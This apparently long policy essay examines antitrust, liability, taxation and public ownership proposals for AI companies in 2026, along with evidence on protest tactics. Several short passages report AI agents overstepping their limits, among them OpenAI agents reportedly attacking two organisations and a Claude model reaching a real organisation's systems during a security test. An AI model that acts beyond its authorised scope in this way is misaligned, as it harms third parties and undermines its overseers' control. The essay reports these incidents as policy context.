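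Blocking a merger is easier than undoing one. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In 2020 the FTC sued to unwind both deals, and in 2025 it lost. AI Now therefore wants regulators to review deals in advance, including those that merger law can miss. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of his colleagues from the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. The CMA also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but dropped the inquiry in 2025 after concluding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

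AI Now suggests banning the largest cloud companies from investing in competing AI developers. The US Justice Department asked for a similar ban in its case over Google's search monopoly but later dropped the request. A ban could reduce competition, since Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor to Amazon or Google without their money.

Equal-access rules would require the large technology companies to treat rivals fairly, without breaking the companies up. A cloud provider could not offer better terms to favoured customers, use a start-up customer's data to build a competing product, or punish the start-up for competing. Regulators would have to decide when two customers with different contracts deserve the same terms, and those decisions would often be disputed. Courts can order access after they find a monopoly. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case told the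 company to share some search data with competitors and barred exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. Imposing access rules on companies that have not lost a case generally takes legislation, like the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services above rivals' services.

Consumer protection law needs the least adaptation. American law has banned deceptive business practices since 1938, whatever technology the business uses. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had misled users about face recognition and trained software on their pictures. Everalbum had to delete the software as well as the improperly used photos. AI Now wants regulators to use this remedy more widely. Deletion is a bigger threat than a fine, because the model is often the company's main asset. But Everalbum was small, and regulators would need far more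 nerve to order OpenAI to delete the models behind ChatGPT.

### "Just use existing laws"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Many Democrats in Congress were alarmed. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) answered that mass panic makes for bad policy and that Democrats could just use existing laws.

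Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the companies want to slow down because they are burning through money, and they call the proposed coordination "cartelization". They may be right about the money, but a company short of cash can still have a dangerous product. Wimbish and Dayen themselves mention a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked two other organisations.

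AI companies have asked for a regulator of their own, the preemption of state laws and immunity from laws against collusion. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that each of these would free them from the ordinary law that makes other industries careful. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. They also revealed facts that led to new rules, such as those on seat belts.

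She expects liability to work through investors as well. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and she thinks nobody will fund a product whose maker admits it could destroy civilisation. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", but private investors have funded both companies through years of such warnings. The threat of a lawsuit is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and a true catastrophe would cost far more.

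Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, thinks existing law covers even the race between AI companies. Wright (2026) reports in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that she relies on a 1934 Supreme Court decision, evidently the Keppel case, about a company that sold children sweets with a gambling element. Competitors who thought this wrong had to copy it or lose sales, and the court let the FTC treat the practice as unfair competition. By analogy, an AI company that skips safety tests to launch first puts pressure on its rivals to skip them too.

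Khan's argument helps with a weakness in the anti-monopoly programme, the risk that more competitors would make the race to develop AI faster and more careless. But the FTC would have to convince a court that a standard exists before it could punish a company for ignoring it. Most people already condemned selling gambling to children in 1934, whereas experts still disagree about which tests an AI model should pass.

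People whom Wimbish and Dayen would not welcome as allies also use the slogan to oppose new laws. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, makes a similar argument for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. Governor Newsom used the argument in 2025 when he vetoed SB 771, which would have fined social media platforms whose algorithms promoted content that violated civil rights laws. He called the bill premature and told lawmakers to find out first whether existing civil rights laws were enough. Teachout avoids this problem by asking for both stronger enforcement and additional safety laws. So does Khan, who in October called on Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

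### May companies agree to slow down?

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the exemption would protect the leading companies from competition, and the anti-monopoly left agrees. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", and Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without an exemption. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots have filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

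This makes it harder for the companies to do what Sanders asked in August. If they agree with one another to stop building more dangerous models, they risk a lawsuit. One company can stop alone, as OpenAI did on 25 September when it paused training of its most capable models, but it may lose customers to rivals that carry on. A statute ordering all of them to stop would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. It is therefore consistent to oppose the exemption and support a pause imposed by Congress.

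### Systems that act on their own

The main reply to Wimbish and Dayen is that legislators wrote the existing laws for people and ordinary products, but AI agents choose many of their own steps. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model reached a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The main federal law against hacking generally punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. If engineers tell a model to attack a simulated network and it attacks a real one, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone who intended to access the real one.

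Competition law has a similar gap, because a conspiracy case requires an agreement. If two shops each run their own pricing program, and each program learns by trial and error that cutting prices starts a price war, prices could stay high even though the owners never made an agreement.

Negligence law works better, because the victim of an attack needs to show only that the company was careless, for instance by leaving a test system connected to the internet. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, 2025). A victim must still prove what went wrong, which is difficult when the company holds the records.

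Some members of Congress evidently want to fill the gaps in existing law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want new civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Both proposals would extend ordinary liability, which is close to what Teachout wants. Neither would help much with a harm so large that suing afterwards is pointless. To prevent such a harm, a government needs the power to stop a model before its release.

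### California's two antitrust laws

California has amended its own antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, twice in two years. The first amendment, AB 325, deals with pricing algorithms that competitors share. Suppose the landlords who own most of the flats in a town all give their rents and vacancies to one program, which recommends that they each charge 6% more. A landlord with empty flats would normally cut the rent, but he has less reason to if he expects the others to follow the recommendation, even if the landlords have never talked to each other.

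Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 325 has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. Sharing the program is not illegal in itself, so whoever brings a case must still prove an agreement or coercion. The law does not cover two shops that use separate programs. It also has little to do with surveillance pricing, which charges people different prices based on their personal data, because landlords who collude through a shared program could overcharge every tenant equally.

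AB 1776, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, closes a gap in California's Cartwright Act, which covered only conduct by two or more companies. From January 2027 it will also be illegal for a single company to monopolise or "monopsonize" any part of trade. A monopsonist is a dominant buyer, such as the only large employer in a town, which can hold down wages because workers have nowhere else to go. This helps explain why unions supported the bill, which the California Federation of Labor Unions describes as a tool against monopolies that drive down pay.

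Federal law already prohibits monopolisation, but AB 1776 encourages state courts to be stricter. Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines "Monopolization"* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the preamble calls federal interpretations "at most instructive" and says California may act against companies with lower market shares. That could matter for AI because Amazon, the largest cloud company, has roughly 30% of the world market, and federal courts seldom treat a company with less than half of a market as a monopolist.

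The legislature amended AB 1776 significantly after the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the final version. A start-up that a cloud company has driven out of the market must therefore persuade a prosecutor to take its case. AI Now holds that antitrust enforcement depends on lawsuits by workers, customers and competitors as well as on federal and state agencies. The lack of such lawsuits may be why CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) calls the law "a hollow victory" for some of its biggest supporters. *Newsom signs California antitrust law targeting dominant companies* (Dillard, 2026) reports that business groups still worry about litigation and costs.

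### Who will enforce the law

Campaigners who rely on existing laws don't need a vote in Congress, where Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. They do depend on enforcement, and AI Now complains that years of inquiries into AI partnerships and cloud computing, in several countries, led to little action. It also reports that in January 2025 only two federal agencies, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were known to have the staff to detect violations that involve AI, and that both have since lost many of those staff.

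The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. At the end of September, the agency was reported to be likely to demand information within weeks (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The inquiry could also force executives to testify (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). Testimony would be useful even if no case followed, since outsiders know little about how the companies test their models. But the administration supports the industry's growth, and its Justice Department has backed OpenAI in The New York Times's copyright case against the company.

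The states depend less on the president. Their attorneys general increasingly apply consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). Republican-governed Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety checks. If it succeeds, it will have imposed a stricter condition on a leading AI company than any the left has so far got through Congress.

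The House could add pressure from January, when Democrats take control after winning the November midterms, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Before the election, Facundo reported in *Rep. Becca Balint Eyes Top Position on the House Antitrust Subcommittee* (2026) that Balint, a Vermont Democrat and critic of monopolies, had put herself forward to chair the subcommittee if her party won. The subcommittee can investigate companies without the Senate's or the president's agreement, but it can't break them up. After its last large investigation of the technology industry, bills on separation and equal access cleared the House Judiciary Committee in 2021, but the full House never voted on them.

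## Public ownership and taxation of AI companies

Campaigners against monopoly want AI companies to be smaller, while Senator Sanders wants the public to own a share of them. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026, would make every large AI company give half of its shares to a public fund. The fund would vote the shares and pay out the returns. Other Democrats would tax the companies in cash rather than shares, and Sanders's staff have proposed a robot tax and a shorter working week. Such ideas are rare in national parliaments, where members who talk about AI and work hardly ever mention compensation.

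### A tax paid in new shares

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with AI sales of more than $200 million a year. The bill counts four kinds of business as AI: running AI data centres; making chips, servers and other hardware for them; developing, distributing or selling large models; and developing or making advanced robots. It uses the moratorium bill's definition of a data centre. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust every year. OpenAI and Nvidia would clearly owe the tax, and a maker of warehouse robots might too. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues in *An End to AI Competition?* that the bill would probably reach well beyond the industry's leaders.

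To give the fund a half stake, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones rather than hand over 50 existing ones. The company would lose no cash, chips or buildings, but its existing shareholders would each own half as much of it as before. Some of them are ordinary savers. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article for The New York Times, Sanders cites the hundreds of billions of dollars in American shares owned by public pension funds as a precedent for public ownership. But under his bill, a teachers' pension fund that held AI shares would lose half of its stake.

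The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of shares, including those that give some founders extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

Companies would keep owing shares after the initial transfer, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. Whenever a company later issued shares, to investors or as pay for its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number, which would keep the fund's stake at 50%. A company couldn't reduce what it owed by buying back its own shares, and one that handed over too few would owe 60%.

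The bill would give Google, Microsoft and Amazon 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, and the fund would take half of the AI businesses only. Unlike AI Now's plan, the bill would let one company keep chips, cloud computing and models together, so a start-up that competes with its own cloud provider would gain little.

Ninety days is also very short. AT&T had almost two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in January 1982, and the boundary between the businesses being separated was clearer. Google uses AI models to answer searches, so somebody would have to decide whether its search engine is an AI business.

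### The commission and its votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The Senate majority leader would draw up four lists of candidates and the Speaker of the House three. The president would nominate members from these lists, subject to Senate confirmation. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. Others would need experience of AI, privacy or managing public funds. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies.

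The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would place representatives on each company's board, and shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

With half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. In companies listed on the stock market, it could usually elect the whole board, because many small shareholders never vote. In a private company with a few large investors, the commission and the other shareholders could deadlock.

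Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but one clause of his bill would make that harder. It bars the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies, or has that effect. If the commission's representatives persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models together, other shareholders could complain that they had violated this clause. The commission could slow down one company without that risk, but the company's customers might then move to a competitor.

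### Where $1,000 a year would come from

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. The table divides the money equally among 340 million people without subtracting those costs.

| Assumption | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
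|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate, 5% payout | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Share values a quarter lower, 5% payout | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | $770 |
| Sanders's estimate, but companies pay dividends of only 1% | $7 trillion | $70 billion | $206 |

If the fund lost a quarter of its value, a family of four would get about $1,030 less each year. Payments would fall gradually because the bill bases them on the fund's average value over the year. If the loss came halfway through the year, that year's payment would be about $900 per person.

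Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chip designers, cloud businesses and other companies, rather than the companies best known for chatbots. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), and an Associated Press report in Newsday put Anthropic at $965 billion. Half their combined value is about $0.9 trillion, or 13% of the fund.

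The source of the cash for the payments is less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders expects the companies' dividends to cover the payments, though he concedes that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the private owners of the other half would get the same amount. That is roughly what the largest cloud companies are spending on data centres this year. Large American companies have lately paid dividends of little more than 1% of their share price, so the last row of the table may be the most realistic.

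Congress would also have to approve the payments, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing if the AI bubble burst, since it would have paid nothing for its shares. That is true of the purchase price, but people who relied on the payments would lose income. Such payments can vary widely. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill uses as an example, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

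### Taxes in cash

In *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), Senator Warren proposes starting with an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, so that bigger centres would pay more. She would also raise taxes on corporations and capital gains, and tax wealth directly, because founders can grow very rich from rising share prices without earning a taxable salary. The revenue would help pay for universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance.

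Warren gives no rate for the energy tax, but a rough calculation shows how much it could raise. Americans use about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If data centres take between 9.5% and 15.3% of that by 2030, as in the projection Cohen cited, each cent of tax per kilowatt-hour would raise between $4 billion and $6 billion a year. Matching the $350 billion that Sanders promises would take a tax of at least 57 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of the electricity. Most of the money for Warren's programme would therefore have to come from her general taxes on companies and the rich. One advantage of her energy tax is that companies would pay it even if they made no profit.

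Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centre operators a low single-digit percentage of their sales. His staff set out the plan in the committee's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). A company that runs AI on its own computers makes no sale to tax, so for the largest operators and customers, the tax would apply to at least a site's costs plus a normal profit. Wyden would exempt small local operators and lower the tax on sites with older equipment. The tax would also cover data centres in space that serve American customers.

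In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation object that a tax on sales ignores costs. The Tax Foundation is a think tank that generally opposes special taxes on single industries. Suppose a company has sales of $100 and costs of $90. A 4% tax on sales takes $4, which is 40% of its $10 profit. If its costs are $98, the same tax takes twice its profit. They argue that existing taxes on profits and capital gains will collect the public's share of an AI boom anyway. Warren would answer that those taxes miss gains that shareholders never cash in.

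Wyden and another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, would also stop data centres from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Lautz and his colleagues estimate that Warner's bill (S. 5054, according to Thomson Reuters) would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, less than a tenth of what Sanders promises for one year. The bill would lose money from 2034, because companies would take the same deductions later. Another progressive idea, according to *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Fulton, 2026), is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process.

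### How ChatGPT counted 97 million jobs

The robot tax comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report that Sanders's staff on the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee published in October 2025. The report is better known for its estimate, which the staff got by asking ChatGPT, that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs (about six in ten) within ten years.

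The staff began with a federal database that lists 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model rated whether, within ten years, AI or machines could do each task fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation, and added up the results.

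Suppose a bookkeeper has four core tasks and two supplementary ones. The model says that AI could do two of the core tasks fully and two partly, but neither of the supplementary ones. If "fully" counts as one and "partly" as a half, the core tasks score three out of four. Counting them double makes that six out of eight, and the supplementary tasks add zero out of two, so the occupation scores 60%. With 100,000 bookkeepers, the method would predict 60,000 lost jobs. (The scale here is invented, since the staff don't explain theirs.)

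The last step, in which the staff turned ratings of tasks into a count of jobs lost, is the weakest. An employer whose software does 60% of a bookkeeper's tasks might dismiss six in ten bookkeepers, but it might also keep them all and take on more clients. The staff adapted the method from research that OpenAI helped produce, which found that language models could affect more than half of the tasks in 46% of jobs. That research used the same kind of rating to estimate how many jobs would change.

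The estimate also leaves out what the machines would cost, whether customers or regulators would accept them, and any new jobs. The report cites economists who found that automation destroyed more jobs than it created between 1987 and 2016, so new jobs may not replace those lost. But the report doesn't describe any check of GPT-4.1's ratings against human experts or past automation. Some results are hard to believe, such as the loss of 40% of registered nurses and 61% of janitors in a decade.

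The staff admit that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call their result one potential future. The result is useful as a rough list of occupations whose written task descriptions look easy to automate. It is too unreliable as a forecast of unemployment for a government to base a tax or a benefit on it, and it could be too high or too low. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and it may have underestimated AI's effect on programming and overestimated the effect of robots on cleaning.

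### The robot tax and the 32-hour week

The robot tax would be an excise on AI and automation at large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by the technology. The report gives no rate and doesn't define a robot, so nobody can say how much the tax would raise. Defining one would be difficult because software that nobody calls a robot can replace workers, just as a self-driving lorry does. Spreadsheet programs, for example, replaced many clerks.

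The staff also want to end the fast tax deductions that make equipment cheaper than workers. They say this would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years, fifty times the estimate for Warner's bill, mostly because they would end the tax break for equipment in general, while Warner would end it only for AI data centres. Much of the revenue would again be money the Treasury would otherwise have collected later.

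A 32-hour week with no loss of pay would give workers their share of the gains from AI as time off, but it would raise no revenue. For someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours, hourly pay would rise 25%, from $25 to $31.25. An employer could afford that without raising prices or cutting profits if AI let each worker produce 25% more per hour. That may be possible for programmers, but a hospital ward needs nurses around the clock, so it would have to employ five for every four it has now. This would create jobs, but somebody would have to pay for them. Higher labour costs could also give employers another reason to automate, though a tax on robots would offset some of that.

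The report also proposes requiring large companies to give their workers at least 20% of the shares over ten years and 45% of the seats on the board. The sovereign wealth fund would pay the same amount to a Google engineer and to a lorry driver who lost his job to Google's software, but only the engineer would get Google shares under this proposal.

### Public computers and public models

Governments could also build AI themselves. The US has run a pilot scheme since 2024 that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model, Apertus, in September 2025 and published details of how they trained it.

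Public AI projects cost governments money and bring in little revenue. They could give universities, hospitals and small companies an alternative to renting from Amazon or Microsoft, and let government agencies inspect the models they use to decide on benefits. At their present size, they won't produce a rival to the strongest models. In 2025 the EU planned a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, a small fraction of the $700 billion that the biggest cloud companies are spending this year. Running a public model also does nothing to restrain private ones. The case for public models is strongest where a cheap, open system is good enough.

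### Would the courts allow it?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and Sanders's fund would pay nothing for its shares. His bill calls the transfer a tax, presumably because courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation after ordering them to set aside part of their crop for the government. A tax that companies can pay only in shares looks rather similar to that order.

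Shareholders would keep all their shares, whereas the growers lost actual raisins, and Sanders's lawyers could point to that difference in reply. But each share would carry half the ownership it did before.

The second difficulty is that Congress must divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. In 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a tax on doing business as a corporation because it was an excise and not a direct tax. The tax in Sanders's bill is nominally on "AI activity", which fits that precedent. But above the threshold the amount is always half of the company's shares, however much AI it sells. A company with AI sales of $201 million would owe half its shares, while one with $199 million would owe nothing. The present court, with its conservative majority, would probably reject the bill on one ground or the other. Taxes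 on electricity or sales would be much safer legally.

### Investment and political control

An investor who buys 20% of a young AI company would know that her stake would shrink to 10% once sales passed $200 million, so she would pay less for it or invest elsewhere. Some companies would keep their sales just below that threshold. Companies already above it would find it harder to raise money, because they would have to give the fund one share for every share they sold.

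The public would also receive a large share of the profits. Of each $100 in profit, the federal government can already take $21 in corporate tax. The fund would own half of the remaining $79, so the public's total share would be $60.50. Sanders can answer that the companies have already built much of what they own, and that slowing investment in AI is one of the plan's aims. But the fund's value depends on the companies' growth, so slower growth would tend to reduce it.

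The American Action Forum's main worry is that companies will compete for the White House's favour as well as for customers, and will use the government's seat on the board to lobby for rules that keep out rivals. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government can't regulate neutrally if it owns part of the companies it taxes, investigates and buys from.

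The left has its own reasons to take this seriously. If the administration's allies had controlled a fund with half of Anthropic's votes during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, the administration could have had Anthropic's directors replaced. If the bill had been law in the summer, Republican leaders would have written all seven lists, and President Trump would have chosen from them.

As safeguards, the bill would give commissioners five-year terms and allow the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the National Labor Relations Board had similar protection, but Trump still dismissed one, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025. Sanders's better reply is that a handful of founders now make these decisions without any public check. This supports public rules, which courts can enforce against both companies and presidents, much more than it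 supports giving presidents influence over the board.

### A public that profits from AI

If every American received $1,000 a year from AI companies, people could see what a law restraining those companies would cost them. A strict safety rule that cut share values by a quarter, for example, would cost each person about $260 a year. Trump sees this as an advantage, and argues in *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) that Americans who benefit from AI's success "will like it better".

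Sanders replies that his fund would give the public power as well as money, and that the commission would have to consider both safety and solvency. A ban on one dangerous product might also cost people little, since the fund would hold shares in the maker's competitors. But voters would see the payment every year and rarely see the commission's work. Norway reduces the problem by investing its oil money abroad, in thousands of companies across many industries, while Sanders's fund would begin with all its holdings in one industry.

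Sanders claims that AI is a public resource because it draws on everyone's books, songs and conversations. DeHaven objects that Norway owned its oil before it had a fund. Most of the work AI draws on belonged to particular people, and if the companies stole it, as the bill alleges, they owe those people more than they owe everyone else. Warren's claim is easier to defend. She says federal research helped to create AI and data centres rely on a shared electricity grid. That supports taxing the industry, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount.

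### The smaller stakes on offer

Trump began talking about public stakes in AI companies in the same month that Sanders introduced his bill. The federal government already has stakes in more than a dozen companies, including Intel. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but the fund still doesn't exist, and DeHaven says it would need an act of Congress. The administration hasn't agreed on what to do with AI shares. Munis (2026) reports in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares towards Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

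OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 1% to 5% of its shares and has discussed the idea with the White House for more than a year, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. By July, Sam Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Anthropic has suggested national funds that own stakes in AI, and Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could finance a basic income.

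Five per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $42.5 billion, and a 5% annual payout from that would give each American $6. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave the same share, the payment would be about $103 a year. Because the companies would donate the shares, the plan would avoid a Fifth Amendment dispute. But the public would have a financial reason to regulate the companies lightly and too few votes to block their decisions. For anyone worried about the public profiting from AI, the small stake is therefore worse than the large one.

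Sanders met Altman for nearly an hour in June. Altman accepted public shares in principle but rejected a 50% stake. Sanders suspects that Altman and Trump hope to "buy off the public" with a small payment. Their interest helps Sanders in one respect, since Republicans who back Trump's plan can't easily call public ownership un-American. But it also lets the companies offer a smaller stake. If they gave away 5% in a deal with Trump, they could tell any later Congress that the public already had its share. Some public stake in AI therefore looks more likely than it did a year ago, but Sanders's bill, which had no cosponsors when he introduced it, probably doesn't.

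## Whether opposition helps or hinders regulation

Senator Sanders has asked for half of every large AI company and a halt to data centre construction, and Congress is unlikely to grant either. People on the left disagree about whether such demands are useful anyway. Some think that refusing AI, or trying to stop it, creates the pressure that makes it possible to pass milder rules. Others think that the left loses credibility, allies and influence over the details of those rules by doing so.

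Opposition could both help and hinder regulation, so the disagreement is about which effect is larger. For example, a law might require a person to review any dismissal that software recommends. The two sides disagree about whether legislators are more likely to pass that rule, and to leave fewer loopholes in it, when other campaigners are demanding a boycott or a halt.

Refusal could help by making moderate demands look reasonable by comparison, or by hurting companies and politicians until they offer something to end it. But people can easily see these effects where they may not exist. OpenAI was discussing its offer of up to 5% of its shares with the White House before Sanders introduced his bill for 50%, so the offer may not be the compromise with him that it resembles.

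### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect of a radical flank in two online experiments.

In the larger experiment, 1,656 people read about two invented climate groups. Everyone read the same description of Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, organised petitions and held peaceful demonstrations. The description of Climate Action Today varied. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

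Average support for the moderate group, Global Warming Warning, was 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the radical group, Climate Action Today, was violent, and 69.3 when it was peaceful. Willingness to sign a petition or attend an event for the moderate group rose from 48.9 to 53.1. In a similar experiment on animal rights, with 1,116 people, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both gains in support were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). The radical groups themselves lost support.

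Only violent or disruptive tactics increased support for the moderates. A more extreme agenda made no significant difference in either experiment. The left's refusal of AI mostly combines drastic demands with ordinary tactics. Sanders introduced a bill, and QuitGPT asked people to cancel their subscriptions. If the experiments are a good guide, the moratorium bill doesn't make Senator Markey's data centre certificate look more or less reasonable to the public.

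Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and the contrast was fresh. Opponents of a real movement also try to persuade the public that its moderates and radicals are the same people.

Other experiments have been less encouraging for radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a survey experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, some of whom read about activists who occupied an office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. These actions reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the action, the larger the loss. A more moderate group gained no support. In an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, reported in *They're going too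 far*, moderates gained from the presence of radicals, but only if the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals.

Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The polling company YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

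The survey had no control group, and a United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, so people who followed the news closely could have heard more about both organisations. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became slightly less supportive of climate policies, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A moderate organisation can apparently gain supporters without increasing support for its policies, but a campaign for AI regulation needs support for the policies themselves.

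In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) studied the group's whole three-year campaign. Newspapers covered it heavily but mostly wrote about the disruption. Articles that mentioned the group fell under "tennis" almost as often as under "climate change", because activists had targeted Wimbledon. Even so, the campaign did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, and it pushed politicians to take a public position on new oil and gas licences, which the group wanted to end. Its effect on support for the wider climate movement was unclear.

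Berglund and colleagues also cite research which found that protests by older American movements rarely changed policy unless public opinion and political allies already favoured the change. By that standard, campaigners against AI are well placed, since most Americans want more regulation.

None of these studies tested Bracy and Kagan-Kans's worry that people who call AI a con lose their influence over AI policy. Climate activists who throw soup at paintings may annoy people, but they aren't denying that the technology they oppose works.

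A few AI campaigners may have gone beyond ordinary tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, both condemned violence. The Austrian experiment suggests that condemning it was politically sensible as well as decent.

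### What the Hollywood strikes won

A strike works by withholding labour that an employer needs, whatever the public thinks of the strikers. The 2023 strikes are the best evidence that refusal can work, because the same studios took a position on AI before and after them.

Before the screenwriters' strike, the studios rejected the Writers Guild of America's proposals on AI and offered annual meetings to discuss technology, according to the union's table of its demands, the studios' offers and the final terms (WGA, 2023). After a 148-day strike, the studios agreed to written rules, which the two sides extended in 2026.

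| Subject | What writers demanded in 2023 | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
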